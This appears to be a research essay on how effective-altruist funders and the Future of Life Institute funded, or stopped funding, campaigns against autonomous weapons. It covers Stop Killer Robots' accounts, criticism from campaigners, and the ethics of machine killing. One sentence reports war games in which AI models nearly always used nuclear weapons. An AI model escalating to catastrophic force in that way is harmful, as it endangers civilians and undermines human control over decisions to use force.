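In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) gave Anthropic an ultimatum over its limits on military use of its AI models. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or in mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), in which Tegmark praised Anthropic and OpenAI for insisting that AI should never kill people without meaningful human control.

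But he didn't want people's safety to depend on a company's internal policy, so he asked lawmakers to write both limits into law, which would bind companies, unlike FLI's 2018 pledge. He also called for the US and the rest of the world to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's objection was narrower. It thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons but that armies might one day need them. Tegmark agreed that they were unreliable, but said that even reliable weapons would feed escalation and spread to armed groups and hostile states. Aguirre had argued much the same in 2020.

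A statement costs almost nothing, so it is evidence of what FLI believes but not of what it spends. The forum in New York that September is somewhat better evidence of spending. FLI co-sponsored it with six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former world leaders to which FLI had given $294,160 in 2024 for other work. FLI's project list still includes education about lethal autonomous weapons, which it describes as one of several "narrow classes" of dangerous military AI.

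### From the pause letter to superintelligence

FLI's work on AGI grew much faster. The March 2023 letter asking companies to pause training their largest models gathered over 33,000 signatures, about 50% more than the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons had by the end of its first year. The 2023 annual report lists 16 grants totaling about $8.6 million, and none of their descriptions mentions autonomous weapons. The largest grant, $1.9 million, went to FAR AI, which researches AI safety, and the second largest, $1.4 million, went to a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

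In 2024 FLI started an index that grades AI companies on safety, and gave $70,000 in prizes for films, games and stories about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In October 2025 it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Statement on Superintelligence*. On 28 September 2026, the day it reported on the forum in New York, FLI urged governments to press AI companies to limit the use of AI to improve itself.

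By February 2026, weapons were one subject among many for the Future of Life Institute. Its newsletter for that month, *DoW vs. Anthropic*, covered the Pentagon dispute, a new campaign called Protect What's Human, a safety bill in Utah, and war games in which AI models nearly always used nuclear weapons.

The pause letter made this turn famous, but FLI had begun it earlier. In 2018, FLI limited a round of research grants to AGI safety. In August 2021, it advised the European Commission on how to regulate general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. The EU presidency, then held by Slovenia, proposed leaving such models out of the AI Act. FLI lobbied until the French presidency put requirements for their developers into the draft in May 2022, half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

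### How a share can fall while the amount holds steady

Suppose funders spend $1 million a year on autonomous weapons and $50 million on all AI risk, weapons included. Weapons get 2% of the money. Five years later, funders still spend $1 million on weapons, but the total has grown to $200 million, so the share has fallen by three quarters, to 0.5%. Even if funders had doubled their spending on weapons to $2 million, the share would have halved to 1%. They would have needed to spend $4 million to keep it at 2%.

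Support for work on autonomous weapons seems to have faded relative to spending on AI risk as a whole. Hilton estimated that total spending on AI risk in 2020 was about $50 million. FLI alone spent nearly that much in 2025, though not all of it on AI. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, an automatically compiled profile whose figures need checking, mentions that Coefficient Giving spent about $50 million on AI safety in 2024. Even if both figures are somewhat too high, the total must have grown a great deal, and there is no sign that money for weapons grew as fast.

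A falling share of funding is evidence about priorities because it shows where the new money went. But weapons campaigners can receive a smaller share without losing any money. A charity that received $100,000 in both years can pay the same salaries in both, apart from inflation, however much others received for AGI research.

### What other effective-altruist funders gave

Outside FLI, so few effective-altruist grants clearly concern autonomous weapons that a single grant can reverse the trend. Apart from Open Philanthropy's small, indirect share of Roff's 2015 grant, the only clear case is the CNAS project on uncrewed systems, which received a total of $200,000 from two funders in 2023. Founders Pledge's fund described none of its 2025 grants as concerning these weapons.

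Measured this way, support peaked after 2022 and then dropped to nothing, but one project accounts for the entire rise and fall. Some general support for FLI may also have helped fund weapons work, which makes the trend even harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy's five smaller grants to FLI ended in 2020, and InfluenceWatch lists Founders Pledge among FLI's funders without giving an amount or purpose.

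Whether support faded also depends on what counts as support. The CNAS grant funded work on rules for encounters between American and Chinese drones, which a campaigner for a treaty wouldn't count. By that stricter standard, there was little support to lose, because effective-altruist funders other than FLI had hardly ever paid for a treaty campaign.

### Who pays for Stop Killer Robots?

Such money would naturally go to Stop Killer Robots. Its 2025 report includes a financial statement, but only for August to December, because the new Swiss association started operating in August. The association had formally existed since 2023, but without funds or staff.

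In those five months it received 720,939 Swiss francs in donations and 477,813 in grants, which with a small sale comes to about 1.2 million francs. It spent about 481,000:

| Item | Swiss francs |
|---|---|
| Media and communications | 110,662 |
| Staff | 105,738 |
| Support for national campaigns | 68,351 |
| Research and monitoring | 52,877 |
| International work, including UN meetings | 62,523 |
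| Financial costs | 39,360 |
| Other operating expenses | 41,912 |

With some financial income, this left a surplus of 734,763 francs. The income can't be reliably scaled up to a full year, because Mines Action Canada, the coalition's former host, may have passed some of it on, and some may have been grants meant for later years. Spending is a slightly better guide, and at the same rate it would come to about 1.2 million francs a year, or roughly $1.4 million at late-2025 exchange rates. FLI spent four times that on media and outreach in 2025. The coalition's accounts understate the campaign's total spending, because members such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch presumably pay their own staff.

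Stop Killer Robots names only one donor, the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva, through which it received most of its funding. The report doesn't name the foundation's own donors. It mentions Etica Funds, an investment company, but only as a partner in writing a statement for investors. It doesn't mention FLI or the effective-altruist funders.

FLI's published grant lists for 2022, 2023 and 2024 don't include Stop Killer Robots either, but the lists are selections, and a donor could have given through the Swiss foundation without either side naming it. So there is no evidence that FLI or any other effective-altruist funder funded the coalition after 2022, though it can't be ruled out. The statement has no figures for an earlier year, so we can't tell from it whether the coalition's income rose or fell. The coalition's membership grew by 10% in 2025, to 301 organisations.

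### What could have caused a decline?

**Advances in AI** are the explanation with the best evidence. FLI wrote that 2022 brought "real, working" general-purpose AI and that its AI policy work had "focused squarely" on it. 80,000 Hours gave a similar reason for its own shift in 2025. Someone who already believed that AGI mattered thousands of times more than weapons would put new money into AGI risk once AGI seemed close. But advances in AI explain a fall in weapons' share of support better than a fall in the total amount, since FLI expanded its weapons work in 2024, well after ChatGPT's release.

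Nuclear weapons also took up some of FLI's attention. In its 2022 report, FLI said the war in Ukraine had renewed concern about nuclear war, and it committed millions of dollars over three years to research on what such a war would do to cities, crops and the ozone layer. In 2023 it made "Artificial Escalation", a short film about AI in nuclear command, rather than another film about slaughterbots.

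FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the largest donors in effective altruism. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund to pay for projects meant to protect the long-term future. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned and its grants stopped. With less money available, other funders could have dropped the causes they ranked lowest, and autonomous weapons would have been an obvious candidate.

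The timing and the known grants give little support to the idea that FTX's collapse reduced funding for work on autonomous weapons. None of the weapons grants described here came from the Future Fund, which operated for less than a year. FLI relied on Buterin's money, and most of its losses on selling assets came in 2021, before FTX failed. The CNAS grants came in 2023, when the shortage of money should still have been severe. FTX's collapse may have stopped someone from starting a new weapons project, but a list of grants would not show that.

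The CCW's Review Conference of December 2021 failed to agree on negotiations, and FLI's report for the following year barely mentions autonomous weapons. That fits the idea that failure discouraged people. Ruhl's advice to donors in 2022 also fits, since he recommended other remedies partly because he thought a treaty was hard to get. This is the only case here in which a funder's adviser gave a treaty's poor prospects as a reason not to fund work on one.

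But FLI reacted differently once the talks had been stuck for a while, helping governments meet outside the CCW, in Costa Rica and then elsewhere. Support among states also kept growing. By August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, up from 46 nine months earlier. The disappointing Review Conference took place in November 2026, so it can't explain earlier events. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but Nakamitsu told reporters that the way to a treaty was "still open", according to Anews.

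A donor might think it pointless to prohibit weapons that armies already depend on. In August 2026, amid drone warfare in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan, the UN and the ICRC warned that a race toward more autonomy in weapons was "already well underway" (Fortune, 2026). Lerner of Founders Pledge thinks autonomous weapons are here to stay, which could lead a donor to favor rules on their use over a ban.

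Others responded to the same facts by doing more. Stop Killer Robots widened its work to AI that helps soldiers choose targets, partly because it saw such software already harming civilians. FLI changed Hehir's title from autonomous weapons to military AI, which suggests a similar widening. Someone who searches only for "autonomous weapons" could mistake this broadening for a decline. None of the funders discussed here has said it stopped funding this work because the weapons had arrived.

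Support may have faded because donors assumed that FLI would pay for work on autonomous weapons. Open Philanthropy made its last grant to FLI in 2020, and Buterin's gift arrived in 2021. After that, donors could see that FLI didn't need $100,000 from them. The problem would also have seemed less neglected because one rich organisation worked on it.

No document shows a funder reasoning this way, and in 2022 Founders Pledge published the opposite view, that the field was under-funded. The assumption would also have been a poor one, because FLI spent most of its new money on other things, and nothing in its published grant lists or the coalition's 2025 report suggests that it was funding Stop Killer Robots.

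## What could disarmament campaigners conclude?

Disarmament campaigners have published almost nothing about how effective altruists rank their cause. Stop Killer Robots and its best-known members don't seem to have commented on the ranking, or on any funder that stopped paying for work on autonomous weapons. Even the best evidence that effective altruists were sceptical comes from FLI. Aguirre wrote in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that he and FLI had a "strong impression" that parts of the effective altruism movement doubted the issue's importance. Campaigners may not have noticed this scepticism, or they may prefer not to criticise possible donors in public.

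### What campaigners have said

Campaigners' few remarks about FLI are friendly. The most direct date from 2015, when Article 36 announced its FLI-funded project with Roff. Article 36 noted that FLI's open letter of that January had listed autonomous weapons, and how people could keep control of them, among the priorities for AI research. Article 36 did not mention AGI. The announcement appears to be the only public comment by a campaign group on FLI's money, and in it Article 36 treats FLI as an ordinary research funder.

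That November, Human Rights Watch (2015), which then coordinated the coalition, credited FLI with organising the open letter against autonomous weapons. It thought campaigners needed the AI community's help to win a ban and to write a good one.

Most criticism has come from people close to the campaign, and it is usually aimed at the wider talk of AI doom. AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the social consequences of AI, charged that the AI safety conversation "remains silent on arguably the most high-stake risks", meaning military systems. Its main examples were Lavender and Gospel, software that Israel has used to select targets in Gaza. The charge is too sweeping, since FLI's campaign and the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy paid for are both exceptions. It is fairer as a criticism of 80,000 Hours, whose ranking has no entry for autonomous weapons.

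AI Now also called the effects of military AI "existential risks that are very real and present". Effective altruists use "existential risk" only for threats to humanity's whole future, so the two groups can use the same term and still disagree about which problem is more urgent.

The AI Now Institute has also republished part of an article arguing that talk of extinction helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation, while companies and governments are in a real race to build AI weapons. In the article, Amba Kak, AI Now's director, complained that letters by industry leaders determine who counts as an expert. FLI lobbied for stricter rules in the EU's AI Act, so the point about regulation doesn't fit it well. Kak's point is harder to dismiss because FLI's letters do rely on famous names, though so did the 2015 letter, which campaigners welcomed.

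Elke Schwarz is vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), according to Tech Policy Press' *Elke Schwarz*. In *Conjuring the End*, Schwarz (2025) criticised the "peculiar, dark narrative" of doom and rebirth that some technology leaders promote. Her opening example is an essay by the investor Peter Thiel. Her complaint is about powerful people in Silicon Valley, and it would be a stretch to read it as ICRAC's opinion of FLI.

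The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which has opposed war since 1915, is further from the worry about AGI. Acheson (2025), in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the writer Dan McQuillan, who thinks AI weapons are dangerous "exactly because AI is a bit crap". He fears that armies will trust error-prone software and tolerate the civilian deaths that follow, whereas people who worry about AGI mostly fear systems that work too well. Both could be right, about different systems or different decades, but they would spend new funding differently.

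Scientific American's *‘Longtermism’ Movement Misses the Importance of War* argued that longtermists pay too much attention to AI and too little to war. The article doesn't appear to come from the campaign, but it is closer to what a campaigner might be expected to say than anything campaigners seem to have published.

### Dignity and law against expected deaths

Human Rights Watch's main arguments in 2015 would still apply if autonomous weapons were proven to kill fewer people than soldiers do. It argued that a machine has no compassion, and that letting one decide who dies is an attack on human dignity. It also invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of the Geneva Conventions and other treaties under which the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" still protect people where no specific rule applies. Human Rights Watch's author had found that most audiences reacted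 to these weapons with visceral dislike, and took this as a sign that the weapons would fail the test of public conscience.

Audiences at a campaigner's talks are a poor sample of the public, and people's dislike of a weapon may fade as they get used to it. Campaigners want to preserve the human decision to fire at a particular place. A sceptic could object that an artillery shell has no compassion either, but somebody still decides where to fire it.

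The legal arguments are more practical. A soldier has to judge what a stranger intends and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and Human Rights Watch doubted that software could do either. It also asked who would answer for an unlawful attack. Suppose a weapon mistakes a wedding party for a group of fighters. A court can't punish the weapon, and the people involved each have a plausible excuse. The operator didn't choose the target, the commander had no reason to expect the error, and the programmer finished the code years ago.

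Effective altruists would usually ask how many deaths result. If soldiers would kill 120 civilians by mistake in a campaign and machines would kill 100, counting deaths favours the machines. Someone who counts deaths could still allow for dignity by treating a killing by a machine as worse than a killing by a person. Soldiers would then be preferable if each killing by a machine counted as more than 1.2 killings by a person.

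An allowance of that size would not change the result of the comparison with AGI. In the earlier hypothetical example, a killing by a machine would have to count as much as 40 ordinary killings for the two causes to be equal, even counting only people alive now. Many campaigners would reject such comparisons anyway. They think of machine killing much as the law treats killing prisoners, which is forbidden even when it would shorten a war.

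Founders Pledge started from a different concern in its advice to donors. Under the heading "Beyond 'Killer Robots'", it stressed strategic risks, which do not depend on whether soldiers die with dignity.

The two sides overlap. Human Rights Watch warned in 2015 about arms races, about leaders going to war more readily, and about what would happen when robots fought robots. It also argued that because nobody could prove whether engineers would ever solve the weapons' problems, states should act before the weapons spread. Open Philanthropy was making a similar argument that year for preparing for AGI.

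The Future of Life Institute (FLI) uses both kinds of argument. It calls autonomous weapons "both immoral and a major threat to global security", and in February 2026 Tegmark called them "affronts to our dignity and liberty". This makes FLI a natural partner for the campaign and may also explain why it kept working on a cause that effective altruists who mainly counted deaths passed over.

### What each side would prohibit

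In 2015 Human Rights Watch wanted a complete ban on developing, making and using fully autonomous weapons. It thought limits on where or how armies used them would fail in the heat of battle. The Stop Killer Robots coalition now has a narrower proposal, which would only regulate some of these weapons. It told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was particularly concerned about weapons that target people and weapons that don't allow meaningful human control (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

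The table applies the two ways of thinking to five cases. The entries are inferences from what each side has published, and individual campaigners and effective altruists would disagree with some of them.

| Case | Dignity, law and human control | Expected deaths and humanity's future |
|---|---|---|
| A border gun that fires at people it classes as intruders | Prohibit it, because it targets people | Low priority, since it would kill few people and is unlikely to start a war |
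| A drone that attacks radars, such as the Harpy | Regulate it, so that people keep meaningful control | Possibly a high priority, if an attack on a nuclear power's air defences could look like the start of a larger one |
| Thousands of cheap drones that hunt people | Prohibit them | High priority if mass killing on that scale is plausible |
| Software that suggests targets to officers | Make laws to ensure that people really decide | High priority if it speeds up a crisis between nuclear powers |
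| A civilian AI model close to AGI | Outside the campaign | Highest priority |

The first two rows matter most to a campaigner seeking funding. The border gun is among the clearest cases for the campaign but among the least important to someone who counts expected deaths, and the Harpy is roughly the reverse. A treaty banning every weapon that targets people could still not cover the autonomous systems most likely to cause a nuclear crisis.

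If campaigners stress nuclear war to win over effective altruist donors, the donors may accept the argument but decide, like Ruhl, that the best response is a hotline between Washington and Beijing. The argument from dignity is less persuasive to these donors, but it leads more directly to the treaty that campaigners want.

### The wider mandate of 2025

In 2025, Stop Killer Robots decided to work on software that finds targets or advises commanders, and on the automation of harm by armed forces more generally. This moved it further from the donors' concerns in one respect and closer in another. Its main aim is still a treaty on autonomous weapons.

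Nicole van Rooijen, who became executive director that January, explained the change in Stop Killer Robots' annual report. She wrote that states and companies were deploying military AI with few constraints and that civilians were already suffering as a result. She also described a "pipeline of harm":

1. Someone collects personal data without people's informed consent.
2. Someone misuses the data to control them.
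3. Algorithms process the data and can pick out individuals as targets.
4. An autonomous weapon, at the very end, may attack them.

A treaty on autonomous weapons covers only the last stage in the development of civilian AI into weapons. The coalition doesn't claim expertise in every stage, but it wants people who work on civilian AI and people who work on weapons to stop treating the two as separate subjects.

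The new mission also commits the coalition to countering "digital dehumanisation", which roughly means treating people as data for machines to sort and act on. Acheson describes how this could happen in a weapon. Engineers give the machine a "target profile", which might consist of body heat, shape or biometric features, and it attacks whatever matches. If the designers or their data associate danger with men of a certain age or with one ethnic group, the weapon will repeat that prejudice.

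Acheson's example from Gaza shows why a treaty on autonomous weapons alone might not be enough. She cites an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which reported that the Lavender system marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspects and that officers checked little more than whether a target was male. One source said the check took about 20 seconds. Because a person approves each attack, Lavender probably falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon.

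WILPF went further than the coalition and asked for a ban on all military use of AI. In February 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, for binding laws instead of guidelines. AI Now wanted a moratorium on military AI until independent tests showed that each system was safe for its particular use. This proposal is the closest of the three to what AI safety researchers do, since it depends on testing.

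The change was probably less sudden than the annual report makes it look. In an undated statement about one of these summits (perhaps the first, in 2023), Stop Killer Robots already mentioned digital dehumanisation and called on states to address all military AI that threatens people's safety.

There is no evidence that funders asked for the wider mandate, and the annual report's account of the decision mentions no such request. A steering committee of nine member organisations, including Amnesty International, Article 36, Human Rights Watch and ICRAC, governs the coalition's strategy. But the original donors of most of the coalition's money are unknown, so outsiders cannot rule out their influence.

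The coalition wants more donors. Van Rooijen planned to broaden its support in 2026, and by that autumn it was advertising for someone to run communications and fundraising, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*. A wider subject may appeal to donors who care about privacy or human rights, so fundraising is a possible motive for the change. But the use of targeting software in Gaza is enough to explain the change on its own.

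Effective altruists seem unlikely to have pushed for this mandate, because digital dehumanisation is even harder to express in expected deaths than autonomous weapons are. However, Founders Pledge and the campaign have similar worries about some subjects, including targeting software. A commander who trusts a machine too much can kill the wrong family or misread a rival's missile launch, and research on how officers use such software would help with both.

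### How much does a funder's departure reveal?

A funder may drop a campaign because it has decided the cause is weak or because it has found another it likes better. Campaigners may assume the first reason, but the two are hard to tell apart from the outside, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose a campaigner thinks there is a 30% chance that a funder considers the cause weak. If it does, there is an 80% chance that it will leave within a few years. If it doesn't, there is still a 40% chance that it will leave for a more promising cause. Out of 100 such funders, 30 consider the cause weak, and 24 of these leave. Of the other 70, 28 leave. So 52 funders leave, and 24 of them, or 46%, considered the cause weak:

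P(considers it weak, given that it left) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

The departure raises the probability that the funder no longer thinks well of the cause from 30% to 46%, but it is still more likely than not that the funder does.

The result depends heavily on how often funders leave causes they like. If a funder almost never does so, and the chance is 10% instead of 40%, the answer rises to 77%. Effective altruists leave much more readily, because they move money on principle when they find a better use for it. If the chance is 70%, the answer is 33%, hardly more than the campaigner's initial estimate. Losing an effective-altruist funder should therefore worry a campaigner less than losing a foundation that has supported disarmament for 30 years.

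A funder's opinion can also be wrong. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the cause is weak, and that the funder recognises a weak cause 60% of the time but mistakes a good cause for a weak one 20% of the time. The chance that it considers the cause weak is then 30%, as before. If it still has an 80% chance of leaving when it considers the cause weak and a 40% chance otherwise, its departure raises the chance that the cause is weak only from 25% to 31%.

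Three departures would raise it to 44% if the funders had judged independently. But effective altruists often use the same framework, and many read the same rankings. If three funders leave because they all trust the same table of scores, a campaigner learns little more from the three departures than from one.

These calculations also assume that a funder withdrew. Apart from FLI, effective-altruist funders had given so little to work on autonomous weapons that there was hardly anything to withdraw. Never having given is even weaker evidence than withdrawing. If 99% of funders who consider a cause weak never support it, and 95% of those who think well of it don't either, then learning that a funder has never given raises the probability that it considers the cause weak only from 30% to 31%. Open Philanthropy's lack of support is slightly stronger evidence, since it studied AI closely and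 still chose other subjects.

The funders' stated reasons are much better evidence. Open Philanthropy wanted to concentrate on the highest stakes, which is compatible with thinking autonomous weapons are a serious problem. Ruhl thought the problem was serious and under-funded but that a treaty was the wrong remedy. Campaigners can't answer Open Philanthropy's reason without arguing about AGI, but they can answer Ruhl's by showing that a treaty without the great powers would change what other countries buy and use. A campaigner who loses a grant should ask the funder why, and whether it would give its reasons publicly.

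### Why other donors might follow

A funder's departure can do harm even when it reveals little, if other donors read too much into it. Suppose one funder leaves because it prefers to fund work on AGI risk. A second assumes the first found a problem and leaves too. A third sees two departures and counts them as two judgments, although the second funder only copied the first. Economists call this an information cascade. The first funder could prevent it by briefly explaining its decision in public.

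The political scientist Charli Carpenter found something similar among advocacy groups. In *"Lost" Causes* (2014) she asked why campaigners take up some issues and ignore others that seem just as serious. She argued that a few organisations at the centre of each network act as gatekeepers. When one of them adopts an issue, smaller groups and donors start to take it seriously, and when the gatekeepers pass it over, a campaign may never start. Gatekeepers also consider how an issue fits with their own and their partners' existing work, so their neglect is poor evidence of how much harm the issue does.

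Autonomous weapons were one of Carpenter's cases. Roboticists and ethicists founded ICRAC in 2009. Human Rights Watch then took on coordinating the new coalition, and within seven months of its launch CCW states had agreed to discuss the subject, which Human Rights Watch called "lightning speed". The order of events in its own account fits Carpenter's theory, but drone strikes were also in the news in those years and might have drawn governments' attention anyway.

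Diplomats and peace groups are much more likely to follow Human Rights Watch or the ICRC, which both support new rules, than effective altruists. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours have more influence on people deciding whether to work on AI safety and on donors interested in AI. By neglecting autonomous weapons, they may therefore have deprived the campaign of engineers and policy researchers more than of money, though nobody seems to have measured this. That would be a real loss, because people trained in AI safety could help answer many of the technical questions about control and testing.

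### What FLI gave the campaign, and what the alliance may cost

FLI is the main counterexample to the idea that people worried about AGI abandoned the cause. By the numbers above, an ordinary funder's decision to stay is more informative than another's decision to leave. Of the 48 funders in 100 that stay, only six, or about 13%, consider the cause weak. But FLI's decision to stay is weaker evidence than an ordinary funder's, because its founders believed in the cause from the start and Buterin's endowment let them keep working on it without taking much away from their other work.

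FLI's help to the campaign is easier to demonstrate than its effect on other funders. In 2013, ICRAC had gathered more than 270 signatures from engineers and other experts. When Tegmark (2015) announced FLI's letter in *Open letter on AI weapons*, over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it, about six times as many, along with over 11,000 other people. The letter also drew attention that the campaign could hardly have bought. Days later, Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, an essay calling for a ban, began with the letter and its most famous signatories.

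Stop Killer Robots' *Make a pledge* still asks supporters to sign two documents from the Future of Life Institute, the AI researchers' letter and the later pledge. UNA-UK, a British member of the coalition, shared the pledge with its readers in 2018. The signatories of the institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* include UNA-UK and New Zealand's branch of the campaign.

Campaigners may also have influenced the Future of Life Institute (FLI). That year ICRAC wrote to Google's leaders about Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, in solidarity with more than 3,100 employees who opposed the company's involvement. According to FLI's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*, the letter asked Google to promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade or use" of autonomous weapons. FLI's pledge, published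 shortly afterwards, uses almost the same words.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 gave campaigners another ally from the AGI side, since Anthropic exists largely because of worry about advanced AI. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) cited the Pentagon's rejection of the company's limits as a reason for governments meeting in Geneva that week to strengthen the draft treaty. It also reported that a January Pentagon memo had apparently dropped the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

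Human Rights Watch was more wary of AI companies than FLI was. Tegmark had praised OpenAI and Anthropic for standing up for human control, but Human Rights Watch pointed out that OpenAI had then signed a contract allowing "any lawful use" of its products. A company's red line is useful evidence that the engineers themselves distrust these weapons, but campaigners would be unwise to rely on the company to keep to it.

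The alliance with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has become more complicated since 2023. Human Rights Watch promised researchers in 2015 that a ban was not meant to curtail basic AI research "in any way". In 2017 FLI quoted Noel Sharkey of ICRAC making a similar promise about innovation. These promises probably helped attract signatures from scientists and companies. Now that FLI has called for a pause and for a ban on superintelligence, someone who opposes killer robots but wants AI to advance quickly may hesitate to sign anything FLI hosts.

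Stop Killer Robots could reduce this problem by hosting its own letter for researchers, although it would have to gather the signatures again. It already makes its own decisions through its steering committee, and nothing in its accounts suggests that it depends on FLI or on effective altruists. The groups have remained close without merging. Peter Asaro, whose liability research FLI funded in 2015, was the coalition's vice-chair in 2025. Richard Moyes's organization, Article 36, which was Roff's partner on a 2015 grant, still sits on the committee.
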